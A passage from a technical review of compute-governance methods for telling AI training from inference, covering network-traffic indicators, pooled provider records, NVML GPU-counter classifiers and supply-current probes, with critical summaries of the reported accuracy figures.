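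A large model may also be divided by layer, with early layers on one group of chips and later layers on another. This is called pipeline parallelism, and the direction of its traffic can help distinguish training from inference. In inference, the first group sends its intermediate results forward, which takes about 16 kilobytes per token for a model with a width of 8,192 and 2 bytes per number. Only the chosen token has to return, which takes a few bytes. In training, the later layers also send back gradients of the same size as the intermediate results, so traffic is roughly equal in both directions.

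*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes using this difference as a control. The operator would declare which chips hold which layers, and the network would let data flow only forward. This would probably require custom equipment, and it is unclear how easily an operator could fool it. The direction of data flow also does not distinguish training from inference under tensor parallelism, because several chips share each layer and combine partial results in both.

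Some inference moves so much data between chips that a simple traffic counter may not distinguish it from training. An operator can run prefill on one group of chips and generate the answer on another, which requires moving the cache of attention data between them. That cache is 8 gigabytes for an 8,000-token text, as noted earlier, so 50 such prompts move as much data as one 400-gigabyte gradient exchange. The timing should differ because users send prompts at irregular times, but a steady queue of documents would smooth out the variation.

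Reinforcement learning falls between the two patterns because the chips that generate answers receive updated parameters repeatedly, 400 gigabytes at a time in this example. An ordinary service receives a full set of parameters only when it starts, expands or changes models, so repeated transfers to chips that otherwise appear to be serving users are a reason to suspect reinforcement learning.

The provider has to read its counters often enough to detect any of these rhythms. If a training step takes 20 seconds, one-minute averages show constant traffic instead of the individual exchanges. The provider also needs the source and destination of the data, since total bytes cannot distinguish islands from a connected group. Each switch has data only on the devices attached to it, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, so someone has to combine the records from many switches. An advantage of this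 approach is that the provider controls the network even when it rents out "bare metal" machines, on which the customer controls all the software.

The case for these traffic indicators is based mostly on reasoning about how training works. Neither Heim and colleagues nor O'Gara and colleagues report an error rate for separating large training runs from large inference services by traffic.

### Taps and traffic limits

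Traffic counters record how much data moved, when and where, while a network tap copies the data itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes installing taps that both sides of an agreement have inspected. These would intercept the data that chips exchange so that it can be compared with the declared work. Operators could add some versions to existing chips, but the strongest need redesigned hardware next to the chip.

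In the inference example from MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, the tap logs the tokens sent to a server and the tokens it returns, and a separate cluster repeats the calculation to see whether the outputs match. A match is good evidence that the declared inference took place, but does not by itself exclude a second job on the same chips. Proving that a cluster ran only the claimed workload is harder, and Baker and colleagues list it as an open research problem. They also want the analysis done on small clusters that both sides can physically secure, because the intercepted data may contain trade secrets.

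Encryption would limit what a tap can read. O'Gara and colleagues note that the H100 can already encrypt traffic to and from the host computer, and that later chips may encrypt their links to one another. Without the keys, a verifier could see only the traffic's volume, timing and destination.

Lucid Computing suggests limiting traffic instead of interpreting it. A device at the edge of each 72-GPU rack would cap outside traffic, averaged over a minute or an hour, at a level high enough for inference but too low for efficient training. Suppose the cap is 1 gigabit per second. A rack that produces 100,000 tokens per second, at about 4 bytes each, would use less than 1% of the cap to send the text. Sending 6 trillion parameters at 1 byte each would take more than 13 hours. But a service that handles video or moves attention caches between racks would need a higher cap, which would leave more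 room for training.

### The MIT Supercloud experiments

The best-known accuracy figure in this field is the 95% that Heim and colleagues cite for distinguishing ten model architectures. It is based on readings from inside the nodes, not on allocation or network records. The readings come from the MIT Supercloud dataset, which Tang and colleagues released in 2022. Weiss and colleagues used the dataset the same year to compare low-compute ways of preparing such readings for a classifier.

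*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) overstates this result by describing it as 95% accuracy in identifying AI training. The classifiers identified which architecture a job used, among cooperative users who had no reason to disguise their work. Knowing the architecture doesn't show whether a job was training or inference, so the 95% figure doesn't measure how accurately the classifiers would detect training. The experiments are still an early sign that routine readings contain usable information about a workload.

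### Runs spread over several providers

Even a perfect classifier can cover only the part of a run that takes place on its provider's machines. A developer could rent 32,500 H100s for 13 separate weeks, under different accounts and at different providers, and carry the partly trained model from one to the next. Each week would use about 7.8 × 10^24 operations, below the EU threshold of 10^25, but the whole run would use about 10^26. Providers can still detect such a run from its rate of compute use, because few customers need so many chips even for a week.

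A developer can also run the parts at the same time, with one or more copies of the model at each provider. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a method for both cases. It begins by comparing each job's total operations, rate and bandwidth between nodes with three thresholds:

1. If the customer declares training, or the job reaches all three thresholds, the label is "training".
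2. If the job reaches only one or two, the label is "potentially training".
3. If it reaches none, the label is "non-training".

For a legal limit of 10^26 operations, the suggested threshold for a single job is 10^24, low enough to also catch the pieces of a larger run. A second program adds up each customer's suspicious jobs. It combines consecutive jobs automatically, and simultaneous jobs only if they exchange more than a set amount of data. If the combined total or rate is too high, the customer is due for inspection.

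The method flags so many workloads because its thresholds are low. Seferis and Fist want a rate limit low enough that a frontier run staying under it would take at least three years. For a run of 10^26 operations, the limit is about 10^18 operations per second, or roughly 2,700 H100s at 40% utilisation. Any inference service of that size would be classified as "potentially training". The program also does not check whether one job continued from another's parameters, so a company with many unrelated fine-tuning jobs could face inspection. Seferis and Fist accept these false alarms because they expect few customers at this scale and consider a missed run more dangerous. Their method is thus a way to choose whom to inspect. They support it with arguments about possible evasions, not with tests on real records.

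To pool the records, providers would have to verify who their customers are, assign each owner the same identifier across all providers, and report the size, rate, timing and outside traffic of large jobs to one another or to a central body. Seferis and Fist think identifiers could replace legal names to protect privacy. Heim and colleagues warn that sharing details of customers' training runs could still raise commercial and antitrust problems.

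Simultaneous runs are harder to identify as parts of one workload when they rarely communicate. Seferis and Fist cite experiments that cut communication about 500-fold, but these used models of at most a billion parameters and only four servers with eight GPUs each. They argue that a frontier model would still exchange a noticeable amount of data at regular intervals. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives two reasons for less confidence. INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet, synchronised only once every 38 minutes, and a developer could deliberately delay some exchanges to break up the pattern.

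At that pace, training a model with 200 billion parameters that sends 400 gigabytes each time uses an average of about 1.4 gigabits per second. This is far more than a text service needs, but not unusual for a customer that moves video or backups. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) concludes that internet monitoring would probably be ineffective against determined and skilled developers, and favours measures such as tracking the chips themselves. Seferis and Fist say their method fails if the parts of a model can train with almost no communication, for example as separate experts that the developer combines at the end.

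There is also little legal basis for pooling. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) wrote in June 2026 that no binding rule requires US cloud providers to check who their customers are or share what they know with the government. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a bill in Congress, RASA, that would extend export controls to remote use of chips. If the bill passed and the government issued rules under it, providers would have to verify buyers and end users. These checks would help link accounts to owners, but pooling would also require job records.

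Ansari notes that provider records do not cover companies that train on their own machines. The problem is greater between states, because a government that controls all its data centres is in effect a single customer and can split a large run into pieces that look harmless. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore gives the number of chips in a workload a low feasibility rating as an indicator for checking a treaty.

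## Classifying workloads from the GPU's own counters

Scheduling and network records show which chips worked together. A monitor can find out what each chip was doing by taking readings from the chip itself. *EROICA* (2025), a paper on troubleshooting large training runs, lists NVIDIA's tools for this. NVML, NVIDIA's management library, reports the state of a single GPU, such as its power draw and memory use. DCGM, the data-centre monitoring tool, does this for whole clusters and adds performance counters. Nsight Compute, which is for programmers who want to speed up their code, gives detailed figures for each kernel (a single program that the GPU runs, such as one matrix multiplication).

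Rahman and Tajdari used only NVML for their classifier. NVML offers the least detail but causes no measurable slowdown when read once a second. Every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016 supports these readings. Rahman and Tajdari regard their results as a lower bound, since a monitor with more information should do at least as well.

### The nine signals

| Signal | What it measures | How it can help |
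|---|---|---|
| GPU utilisation | Share of time in which any kernel was running | Shows gaps in the work, such as waits for users' requests |
| Memory utilisation | Share of time in which the chip was reading or writing its memory | Hints at whether memory limits the speed |
| Memory used | Megabytes that programs have reserved | Training needs room for gradients and optimizer data |
| Power draw | Watts | Rises with the amount of arithmetic and data movement |
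| Temperature | Degrees Celsius | Gives a smoothed record of recent power draw |
| Multiprocessor clock | Speed of the arithmetic units | Drops when the chip reaches its power or heat limit |
| Memory clock | Speed of the memory | Helps to separate active chips from idle ones |
| PCIe data sent | Traffic from the GPU to the host computer | Saved copies of a model leave this way |
| PCIe data received | Traffic from the host computer to the GPU | Training examples and users' prompts arrive this way |

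GPU utilisation is 100% both when a chip runs one tiny kernel after another and when its Tensor Cores multiply large matrices at full speed. The second draws more power, so the classifier also uses the ratio of power to utilisation. High utilisation at low power fits a model that generates text one token at a time and mostly waits for memory. High utilisation at high power fits training, but also the prefill phase of inference.

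Of these readings, Rahman and Tajdari checked only power against an outside instrument. They connected a desktop computer with an RTX 5080, a consumer GPU, to a smart plug and compared the plug's power reading with NVML's every second. For ordinary workloads, the power at the wall was about 0.97 times the NVML figure plus 76 watts for the rest of the computer. NVML therefore tracked changes in the GPU's power well on average, although individual wall readings typically differed from this line by 38 watts. They did not repeat the check on a data-centre GPU.

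### From readings to features

The classifier cuts the readings into windows of 5 to 60 seconds and computes 166 numbers, called features, for each window. Of these, 117 are simple statistics, 13 for each of the nine signals, including the mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum, and several percentiles. Another 15 describe repetition over time. The remaining 34 combine signals or measure particular signs of training or inference, such as the share of time the chip was idle.

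Some features describe the level of a signal, and others describe its shape. Suppose a small GPU's power alternates between 50 and 70 watts, and a large GPU's between 500 and 700. The means are 60 and 600 watts, but the standard deviation divided by the mean is 0.17 in both cases. A classifier that uses this ratio can recognise the same pattern on both chips.

Energy is power added up over time, so a GPU that draws 600 watts for 30 seconds uses 18,000 joules. Training tends to keep power high for the whole window, while generating text often leaves the arithmetic units idle. Rahman and Tajdari cite POLCA, a study of language models in Microsoft's Azure cloud, which found that inference used less power than training. They expect energy to become more important as operators learn to manipulate other signals, because the backward pass takes extra energy for every token. But NVML does not count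 tokens, so the classifier has to use energy together with other features. One of these is the correlation between power and memory use, which can show whether memory fills up while the chip is computing heavily or only loading a model.

Memory use also differs because training stores more than the model. In a common set-up with 16-bit arithmetic and the Adam optimizer, each parameter takes 16 bytes: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy and two running averages that the optimizer keeps. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs 112 gigabytes for training, not counting intermediate results, but only 14 gigabytes plus a cache for inference. Training software reserves most of this memory during the first few steps and then reuses it, so memory use climbs quickly and then levels off. The classifier measures the increase over the first 30 seconds and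 the time memory use takes to level off.

This sign has exceptions in both directions. LoRA needs gradients and optimizer data only for the small set of added parameters, so its plateau can be close to that of inference. Some inference software reserves a large cache at startup, which also produces a steep climb and a flat line. The plateau features depend on the start of a job, so a monitor that uses 5-second windows, or starts observing halfway through a run, needs a separate record of that start.

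Periodicity matters because training repeats the same step over and over. The classifier measures it with autocorrelation, which compares a signal with a copy of itself shifted by k seconds:

r(k) = Σ (x(t) − m)(x(t + k) − m) / Σ (x(t) − m)²

Here x(t) is the reading at second t and m is the mean over the window. If a training step takes 10 seconds and power dips at the end of each one, the dips line up after a shift of 10 seconds and r(10) is high. Rahman and Tajdari compute r for utilisation, power and memory at shifts of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 seconds. They also use a Fourier transform to split the power readings into regular cycles and measure how strong each cycle is.

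With one reading per second, these methods can only identify cycles of two seconds or longer. Small models often complete several training steps per second, so NVML readings at this rate cannot distinguish individual steps. The classifier can still detect slower cycles, such as the pauses when the software saves a copy of the model or finishes an epoch (one complete pass through the training data). However, a 30-second window contains two repetitions only if the cycle takes 15 seconds or less.

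### From features to a verdict

A random forest uses the features to estimate the probability that a window is training. It consists of 400 decision trees, each a branching series of yes-or-no tests. One tree might test whether mean power exceeds 300 watts and, if it does, whether memory use stayed level. Each tree is trained on a different random sample of labelled windows, and the feature tested at each branch comes from a small random selection. The trees therefore make different errors, which partly cancel out when the forest averages their results to get the probability.

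The user can choose the probability threshold for raising an alarm without retraining the forest. A regulator looking for secret training might flag every window above 0.3 and accept more false alarms. A cloud provider that doesn't want to bother its customers might choose 0.8.

Rahman and Tajdari compared the forest with three other methods on the same features. XGBoost, which also uses decision trees, reached 98.1% accuracy, compared to the forest's 98.2%. A support vector machine reached 96.2%, and logistic regression, which adds up the features with fixed weights, reached 89.8%. Logistic regression's lower accuracy suggests that the features are informative mainly in combination. For example, high power may be a sign of training when memory use is flat and of something else when memory use fluctuates, which a weighted sum of the two can't express.

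For practical use, they split the decision between two forests. The first separates AI from non-AI work and uses all the features. The second separates training from inference and uses only the shape and timing of the signals. It excludes the absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed because they depend on the chip and the size of the model, and because an operator could imitate them.

Levels alone are not enough to distinguish training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari measured arithmetic intensity, the operations performed per byte of data the chip moves, for 286 inference configurations on one H100. Of these, 101 (35%) fell within the range for training. Language-model prefill in 32-bit arithmetic matched training almost exactly, and image classifiers entered the range when they processed many images at once. Generating text token by token stayed limited by memory. Rahman and Tajdari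 chose these configurations as difficult cases, so 35% is not an estimate of how often ordinary inference falls within the training range.

### The test runs

Rahman and Tajdari presented the classifier at a workshop of the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026. They have released their code and invited others to try to defeat the classifier. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supports international limits on AI training.

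The dataset consists of 1,404 labelled runs that used about 117 GPU-hours in total:

| Type of run | Runs | What they include |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 446 | 180 runs of small image and language models, 72 with copies of a model on several GPUs, 152 with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters split across GPUs, 42 with LoRA |
| Disguised training | 421 | Training that imitates inference or non-AI work, or hides among it |
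| Inference | 352 | 264 runs of language models, 49 of image classifiers, 39 of other models such as speech recognition |
| Non-AI work | 185 | 65 scientific computations, 36 of cryptocurrency mining, 36 of rendering or video processing, 34 with an idle GPU, 14 others |

The runs used nine NVIDIA GPU models from four generations. Three are consumer products (the RTX 4050, 5080 and 5090) and six are data-centre GPUs (two versions of the A100, two of the H100, the H200 and the B200). Not every workload ran on every GPU, partly because the larger AI models don't fit in the memory of the smaller GPUs.

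The 1,404 runs took about 65 hours of wall-clock time in total, an average of less than three minutes each. Start-up, when memory fills and the first data arrives, therefore makes up a much larger share of this dataset than of a commercial training run that lasts weeks. This probably makes the memory features look more useful than they would be for a monitor that samples a random window from a long run.

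### Accuracy on the whole dataset and on ordinary work

Rahman and Tajdari tested the forest by cross-validation. They divided the runs into five groups, trained the forest on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had served as the test. All windows from the same run stayed in the same group. The 30-second windows started every 15 seconds, so consecutive windows shared half their data, and splitting a run between groups could have meant testing the forest on data used to train it.

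On the whole dataset, the forest correctly classified 98.2% of 30-second windows. It caught 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others, which would produce many false alarms in a large fleet. Accuracy varied little with window length. It was 98.15% with 5-second windows, 98.8% with 10-second windows, and between 98.2% and 99.0% with windows of 15 seconds to two minutes.

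Accuracy falls only slightly with a 5-second window, even though the window contains just five readings of each signal, too few to compare a reading with one from 5, 10 or 20 seconds earlier. The forest must therefore get most of its accuracy on this dataset from signal levels, short-term variation and any information about the start of the run, rather than from the slow repeating pattern of training steps.

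The 98.2% must include disguised training, although Rahman and Tajdari present it as a result for ordinary workloads. It covers 1,396 runs, and only 983 runs in the dataset are not disguised. The forest was also trained on other examples of the same disguises, so the figure doesn't measure how well it would handle a new one.

The reported accuracy on new runs of ordinary workloads alone is 100% when the forest is trained on data from all nine GPU models. This seems to conflict with the 3.06% false-positive rate, because every disguised run is training, so false positives can only come from ordinary inference and non-AI work. The 100% figure probably comes from a forest trained without disguised runs. A forest that is also trained on runs disguised as inference will misclassify some real inference as training. If this explanation is right, a provider with honest customers would do better with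 the forest trained only on ordinary workloads.

A perfect score on new runs is also weak evidence that the forest can classify new programs, because it had usually learned from other runs of the same program. Rahman and Tajdari ran each workload about nine times on average, on different GPUs and in different configurations. In a harder test, they left out all runs of one ordinary workload, trained on the rest, and repeated this for each workload. The average accuracy was 97.6%. This figure is the most relevant one for a provider whose customers write their own software, although the forest could still get a few workloads badly wrong with an average that high.

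| Test | What was new to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset, with disguised training | The run | 98.2% |
| Ordinary workloads | The run | 100% |
| Ordinary workloads | The program | 97.6% on average |
| Learned from eight GPU models | The ninth GPU model | 99.4% to 100% |
| Learned from one data-centre GPU model | Another data-centre GPU model | Above 90% |
| Learned from one consumer GPU model | A data-centre GPU model | Often below 50% |

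### GPU models that the classifier has not seen

A regulator would not want to collect labelled data for every new chip, so Rahman and Tajdari held out each of the nine GPU models in turn, trained the forest on the other eight, and tested it on the one held out. It was 100% accurate for eight of the nine, apparently on ordinary workloads only. For the B200, they report 99.4% in one place and 99.8% in another.

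The result is much worse when the forest learns from a single consumer GPU. Its accuracy on data-centre chips is then often below 50%, which is worse than chance. Rahman and Tajdari don't analyse the cause, but the features suggest one. The laptop version of the RTX 4050 has 6 gigabytes of memory, so a forest that learns only from this chip may learn to label jobs that use more than 4 gigabytes as training. Almost any serious job on a B200, which has 192 gigabytes, exceeds that 4-gigabyte threshold, so the forest would label inference as training too. The same can happen with power. The workloads also differ, because a laptop can't train a model with 70 billion parameters and so provides no examples of such a run.

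Data-centre GPUs resemble one another more closely, and a forest trained on one of them is more than 90% accurate on the others. Training on several GPU models improves accuracy further, probably because no single memory or power threshold works on all of them, so the trees have to rely on features that do. Rahman and Tajdari consider the poor results from consumer GPUs irrelevant to governance, because a regulator could easily obtain data from several kinds of data-centre chip.

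The test with eight GPU models is easier than classifying workloads on a truly new chip. When one version of the A100 was left out, the other remained in the training data, and when the H200 was left out, two closely related H100s remained. The B200 shares its Blackwell generation with two of the consumer GPUs. Only the RTX 4050 had no other GPU from its generation in the test. The forest was also trained on many of the same programs running on the other chips. This probably explains why a forest trained without data from the RTX 4050 reached 100% on it, while one trained and tested on that GPU alone reached 95.1%. A regulator would eventually have to classify a new program on a new generation of chips, but the published tests vary only one of these at a time.

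### Detailed counters for each kernel

WAVE (Xu et al., 2026) uses far more detailed readings, collecting Nsight Compute counters for every kernel, including the number of operations and the bytes loaded from memory. Its code, published as sept-usc's *Wave*, uses these counters to check claims about a language model's size. This works because a model's width and number of layers determine the size of its matrix multiplications.

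Suppose a company charges customers for a model with at least 10 billion parameters. WAVE searches for a smaller model that would have produced the same counter readings. The claim stands unless WAVE finds one, in which case the company may be running a smaller model than it advertised. WAVE can check a maximum size similarly. In the tests, Xu and colleagues set the claimed size to 0.75 or 1.25 times the true one, so they knew whether each claim was right. They provide data from the RTX 4090, the RTX 5080 and the H100.

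According to Rahman and Tajdari, WAVE also identifies families of inference workload with 87% to 93% accuracy from 24 counters per kernel. That is lower than their own 98.2%, but they acknowledge that the scores are not directly comparable. Their forest only classifies workloads as training or not training, so guessing would be right half the time if both were equally common. With ten equally common families, guessing would be right only 10% of the time, so 90% accuracy would be harder to achieve than 98.2% with two classes. The workloads and most of the GPUs were also different. Ranking the two methods would require running both on the same jobs with the same categories.

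NVML readings cannot confirm that a company is serving a model of a particular size. WAVE tests what an operator has claimed about a job, but it assumes that the job is inference. Nsight Compute is too slow for continuous use, since Rahman and Tajdari put the slowdown at 1,200% to 5,300%. A verifier could still use it on a short sample of work after a lower-overhead method had given reason for doubt.

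### What DCGM counters might add

DCGM gives more detail than NVML with less overhead than Nsight Compute. Rahman and Tajdari suggest using its counters for Tensor Core activity and for traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs in the same server, but they did not test either.

Tensor Core activity should mainly help separate AI from other work. Cryptocurrency mining and most rendering can keep a GPU fully utilised and hot without multiplying many matrices, so their power and utilisation may look like training while the Tensor Cores are almost idle. The counter should also help distinguish training from token-by-token generation, which keeps the Tensor Cores waiting for memory. It would do little to separate training from prefill or from inference on large batches of documents, and NVML levels are also least informative in those cases.

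NVLink traffic is more promising for this, because GPUs exchange parameters and gradients during training but not during inference. A developer might train a model with 70 billion parameters on eight GPUs, each of which stores an eighth of the model. In every step, each GPU fetches the parameters it lacks for the forward pass, usually fetches them again for the backward pass, and then exchanges gradients. At 2 bytes per number, each operation brings about 122 gigabytes to every GPU, for a total of nearly 370 gigabytes per GPU per step. This total does not depend on the number of tokens in the batch. When eight GPUs share a model's layers for inference, they exchange intermediate results instead, and the traffic rises with the number of tokens.

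NVLink traffic is not among Rahman and Tajdari's nine signals, so their forest can only have detected it through indirect effects, such as lower power while the GPUs wait for data. They believe the forest learned to recognise this traffic, and they partly credit that for its good results on training with several GPUs. Adding the NVLink counter to the same experiments would show how much of the traffic pattern the indirect effects capture.

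Which counters to use is also an open question outside AI governance. *Privacy-Preserving Performance Profiling of In-The-Wild GPUs* (2025) proposes that chip designers collect counter data from GPUs in customers' hands to improve later designs. It lists among the main challenges which counters are available and how accurately they reveal the running application. Counters that identify workloads well also create a privacy problem, because the chip designer can learn more about its customers from them.

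### Larger clusters, other chips and reinforcement learning

Every run in the NVML dataset used a single server with at most eight GPUs. The largest model that Rahman and Tajdari trained had 70 billion parameters, although they ran inference on one with 671 billion. Regulators care most about much larger runs. A frontier training run uses thousands of servers, and its GPUs also wait for data from other servers over a slower network. Rahman and Tajdari expect training to remain distinctive at that scale because it requires so much communication. This is plausible, but the waiting would change the power and utilisation patterns that the forest has learned.

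Rahman and Tajdari note that the ordinary workloads also leave out data processing, predictive analytics and inference for many users at once. The last is probably the most important omission. A busy chatbot service combines requests from many people and keeps its GPUs working steadily, so it looks more like training than a test program that answers a few prompts and stops does. The 3.06% false-positive rate may therefore understate the rate on a commercial inference cluster.

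Reinforcement learning is not among the listed types of training either. If a developer generates answers and updates the parameters on the same GPUs, the readings should alternate between inference-like and training-like. A classifier that labels each window separately would presumably return a mixture of both labels, and the verifier would need a rule for how many training windows it takes to classify the whole workload as training.

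Providers can also divide one GPU among several customers. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared and colleagues warn that this kind of virtualisation hides low-level telemetry and makes it impossible to attribute the chip's use. A power reading for the whole GPU would then mix one customer's training with another's inference. The problem should affect small jobs more than large training runs, which normally occupy entire chips.

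Rahman and Tajdari tested only NVIDIA GPUs released since 2020. They leave chips from AMD and Huawei, Google's TPUs, and Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia to future work. These chips have comparable readings for power, temperature and memory, but the classifier would need new labelled data from each of them, since even switching between NVIDIA products can make it inaccurate.

There is better evidence that companies can collect detailed readings from a large fleet in daily use. *LatencyPrism* (2026), from researchers at Alibaba, describes a monitoring system that had run on thousands of AI chips for more than six months. It looks for unusual delays in language-model inference and distinguishes delays caused by the workload from those that indicate a fault, with an F1 score of 0.98. The system doesn't detect training, so its score doesn't show how well the NVML classifier would work on a large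 fleet. But a provider with such a system already has much of what it needs to collect readings and return results within seconds, and could use it to test a classifier on real customers' workloads.

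## Classifying workloads from the current a GPU draws

NVML readings reach the monitor through software that the operator usually controls. The verifier can avoid that software by clamping a current probe around the GPU's power cable and connecting it to a separate recorder. The GPU then runs no monitoring software, so its work does not slow down. The probe measures only one signal, compared with NVML's nine, but the verifier can read it millions of times per second.

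### How the probe works

Gargiulo and Kulp used a Rogowski coil, a coil of wire that closes into a loop around the cable. When the current in the cable changes, its magnetic field changes too and produces a voltage in the coil:

v = M × dI/dt

Here I is the current, t is time and M is a constant that depends on the coil. The probe's electronics add up this voltage over time to recover the shape of the current. The loop has to enclose all the supply wires but none of the return wires, because the magnetic fields of the outgoing and returning currents would cancel if it enclosed both.

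A GPU that takes 600 watts from a 12-volt cable draws 50 amperes. The probe's output changes by 50 millivolts per ampere, so if the current suddenly falls to 40 amperes, the output drops by half a volt. If the current then stays there, the output returns to zero within a few hundredths of a second, because a steady current produces no voltage in the coil. The probe therefore can't distinguish a constant 10 amperes from a constant 50. It also can't measure total energy, a quantity that would help with compute accounting.

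The probe records changes in current between 34 hertz and 30 megahertz, so it cannot directly detect a training step that repeats once per second. But the current also has a fast ripple that is stronger in some phases of the step than in others, so its strength rises and falls once per step.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) adds that the probe records current but not power, because it does not measure voltage. It also misses the current that reaches the GPU through its motherboard slot instead of the cable.

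### Recognising programs on supercomputers

Researchers had identified programs from their electricity use before anyone proposed doing so for AI governance. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Copos and Peisert (2020) wanted to find people who misused supercomputers, for example to mine cryptocurrency. They put one sensor on the power supply of a rack of 36 computers, took 120 readings per second, and ran 12 scientific test programs 50 times each.

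Copos and Peisert report precision of up to 97% and recall of 95%, but the results varied widely. A random forest identified three programs perfectly but found only 3% of the windows from another, which it confused with programs whose current looked similar. They also added recordings of several programs together to imitate a shared rack. The most demanding programs remained the easiest to recognise, and one still had a precision and recall of about 93% when combined with ten others.

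*Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures* (Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues, 2021) applied the same idea to an IBM server, using external power meters that took 200 readings per second. The classifier compared each new recording with the most similar labelled ones. It reached a macro-F1 of 98% on one version of the test programs and 85% on another that divided the work among processors differently.

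Both teams used ordinary processors, not GPUs, and assumed that users did not disguise their programs. Their classifiers also chose from a fixed list of known programs, whereas a verifier needs to recognise training in general, including training of models the classifier has never seen.

### A classifier for the current of one GPU

Gargiulo and Kulp tested this on one NVIDIA H200. They ran 17 open language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and recorded each ten times in each of four modes: inference, full fine-tuning, LoRA, and fine-tuning with gradient accumulation. This gave 510 training traces and 170 inference traces of five seconds each. Another 250 traces came from 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting, copying memory, plain matrix multiplication and an idle GPU.

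Thirty features summarize each of the 930 traces. Fourteen give the share of the signal's power in different frequency bands, and eight describe the overall shape of the spectrum. The other eight come from the envelope, the signal's strength over each 2 milliseconds. They measure, for example, how regularly the envelope repeats and how much of the time the GPU is quiet. No feature depends on the absolute strength of the signal.

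Like Rahman and Tajdari, Gargiulo and Kulp used two random forests in sequence. They repeatedly trained the forests on traces from some of the language models and tested them on traces from the others. On these unseen models, the forests misclassified about 32 of the 930 traces, for an accuracy of 97% and a macro-F1 of 0.955. Labelling every trace "training" would have given an accuracy of 55%.

The optimizer update, the most distinctive part of a training step, appears in the envelope as a short, deep dip. Gargiulo and Kulp measure its depth as

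depth = 1 − (lowest average of the envelope over 20 milliseconds) / (median of the envelope)

If the envelope is usually 10 units and falls to 3 during the update, the depth is 0.7. Forward and backward passes are fairly flat, so their depth is close to 0. The envelope also dips when the GPU is idle, but the remaining signal is then mostly high-frequency noise, whereas during an update it is mostly low-frequency. The test was added to catch disguised training, but the same dip appears in undisguised training.

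### Why low frequencies are enough

Less than 1.5% of the signal's power lies above 20 kilohertz in any phase of training, and about 0.4% in inference. Kimpson found a similar result on the same type of GPU, with 99.3% of the variation in a training trace below 20 kilohertz.

The structure of the work probably explains part of this. If a forward pass through 40 layers takes 200 milliseconds, each layer takes 5 milliseconds, and a pattern that repeats with every layer has a frequency of 200 hertz. Individual kernels within a layer produce faster changes, but few are short enough to repeat more than 20,000 times per second. Capacitors on the GPU's circuit board also smooth the fastest changes before they reach the cable. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the phases differ most clearly below 200 hertz.

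To find how fast a recorder must sample, the researchers downsampled the same traces and repeated the test. A recorder can only capture frequencies up to half its sampling rate.

| Readings per second | Highest frequency captured | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 million | 4.9 megahertz | 96.6% | 0.955 |
| 305,000 | 153 kilohertz | 96.1% | 0.948 |
| 76,000 | 38 kilohertz | 92.1% | 0.901 |
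| 38,000 | 19 kilohertz | 94.6% | 0.928 |

Accuracy falls by only two percentage points with 256 times fewer readings. Accuracy is higher at 38,000 readings per second than at 76,000, so differences of this size probably don't mean much. A verifier could use a much cheaper recorder and store far less data.

### What the test leaves out

Gargiulo and Kulp made the classifier's task easier by ensuring that every training trace contained at least one complete optimizer update. For gradient accumulation, they used at most four batches per update so that the whole cycle would fit into five seconds. If a training step takes 20 seconds, about three quarters of five-second windows contain no update, and the classifier has to recognise training from the forward and backward passes alone. A longer window would solve this but delay the classification.

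The inference recordings cover only prefill, run at the same batch size as training. This makes inference harder to distinguish from training, since prefill resembles training. But the recordings omit decode (token-by-token generation), which takes up much of a commercial service's time.

Kimpson later filled this gap by rebuilding the classifier from the published traces, with 25 features and about 200,000 readings per second, and applying it to new recordings of a different model. It flagged 100% of honest training, 2.4% of prefill and no decode. This suggests that the classifier works on unfamiliar software, at least on the same type of GPU. But his version was only 90.8% accurate on the original traces, so its errors may partly reflect differences in how he processed the signal.

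### Modelling only the declared work

Kimpson also tested a different design, which he calls a signature check, in which the detector never learns what training looks like. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* had proposed that a verifier record the signals of permitted work on the operator's chips and later investigate any signal that differs from them. According to Kimpson, nobody had tried this with sensors outside the chip.

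He recorded 23.4 hours of current on one H200, using a small language model with 168 million parameters. The declaration covered decode, prefill and idle. He cut the recordings into five-second windows and computed 25 features adapted from those of Gargiulo and Kulp.

An isolation forest then measures how much a window differs from the declared work. To build each of its 500 trees, the software takes a random sample of declared windows and splits it again and again. For each split, it picks a random feature and a random cut-off, and separates the windows above the cut-off from those below. A window with unusual values tends to end up alone after only a few splits. The score is

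s = 2^(−h/c)

where h is the average number of splits it takes to isolate the window, and c is the number expected for a typical window. For a sample of 256 windows, the software's default, c is about 10.2. A window that takes 10.2 splits scores 0.5, and one that takes only 5 scores 0.71.

Kimpson set the alarm threshold on separate recordings of declared work, so that the forest would not be scoring windows it was trained on. He scored 340 windows, half decode and half idle, and set the threshold at 0.629, the 95% quantile, which 5% of the scores exceed.

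On declared work from another day, the detector flagged 0.6% of decode windows and 0.1% of idle windows. Both false-positive rates are well below the 5% target used to set the threshold. The idle recording used to set it happened to score higher than usual, which pushed the threshold up. The decode rate is uncertain because it is based on 2 flagged windows out of 340.

Every second, the monitor scores the window covering the last five seconds. It raises an alarm when at least three of five consecutive windows score above the threshold, and ends the alarm after five in a row score below it. If the windows were independent, a false-positive rate of 0.6% per window would cause a false alarm in only about two of every million sets of five. But consecutive windows share four of their five seconds, so one unusual second can affect five windows, and the real risk is higher.

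The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Almost all of that time was idle, and the half hour of decode is too short to show how often a busy inference service would cause false alarms. The monitor detected all 188 scored episodes in which training alternated with declared inference.

### When the operator forgets to declare something

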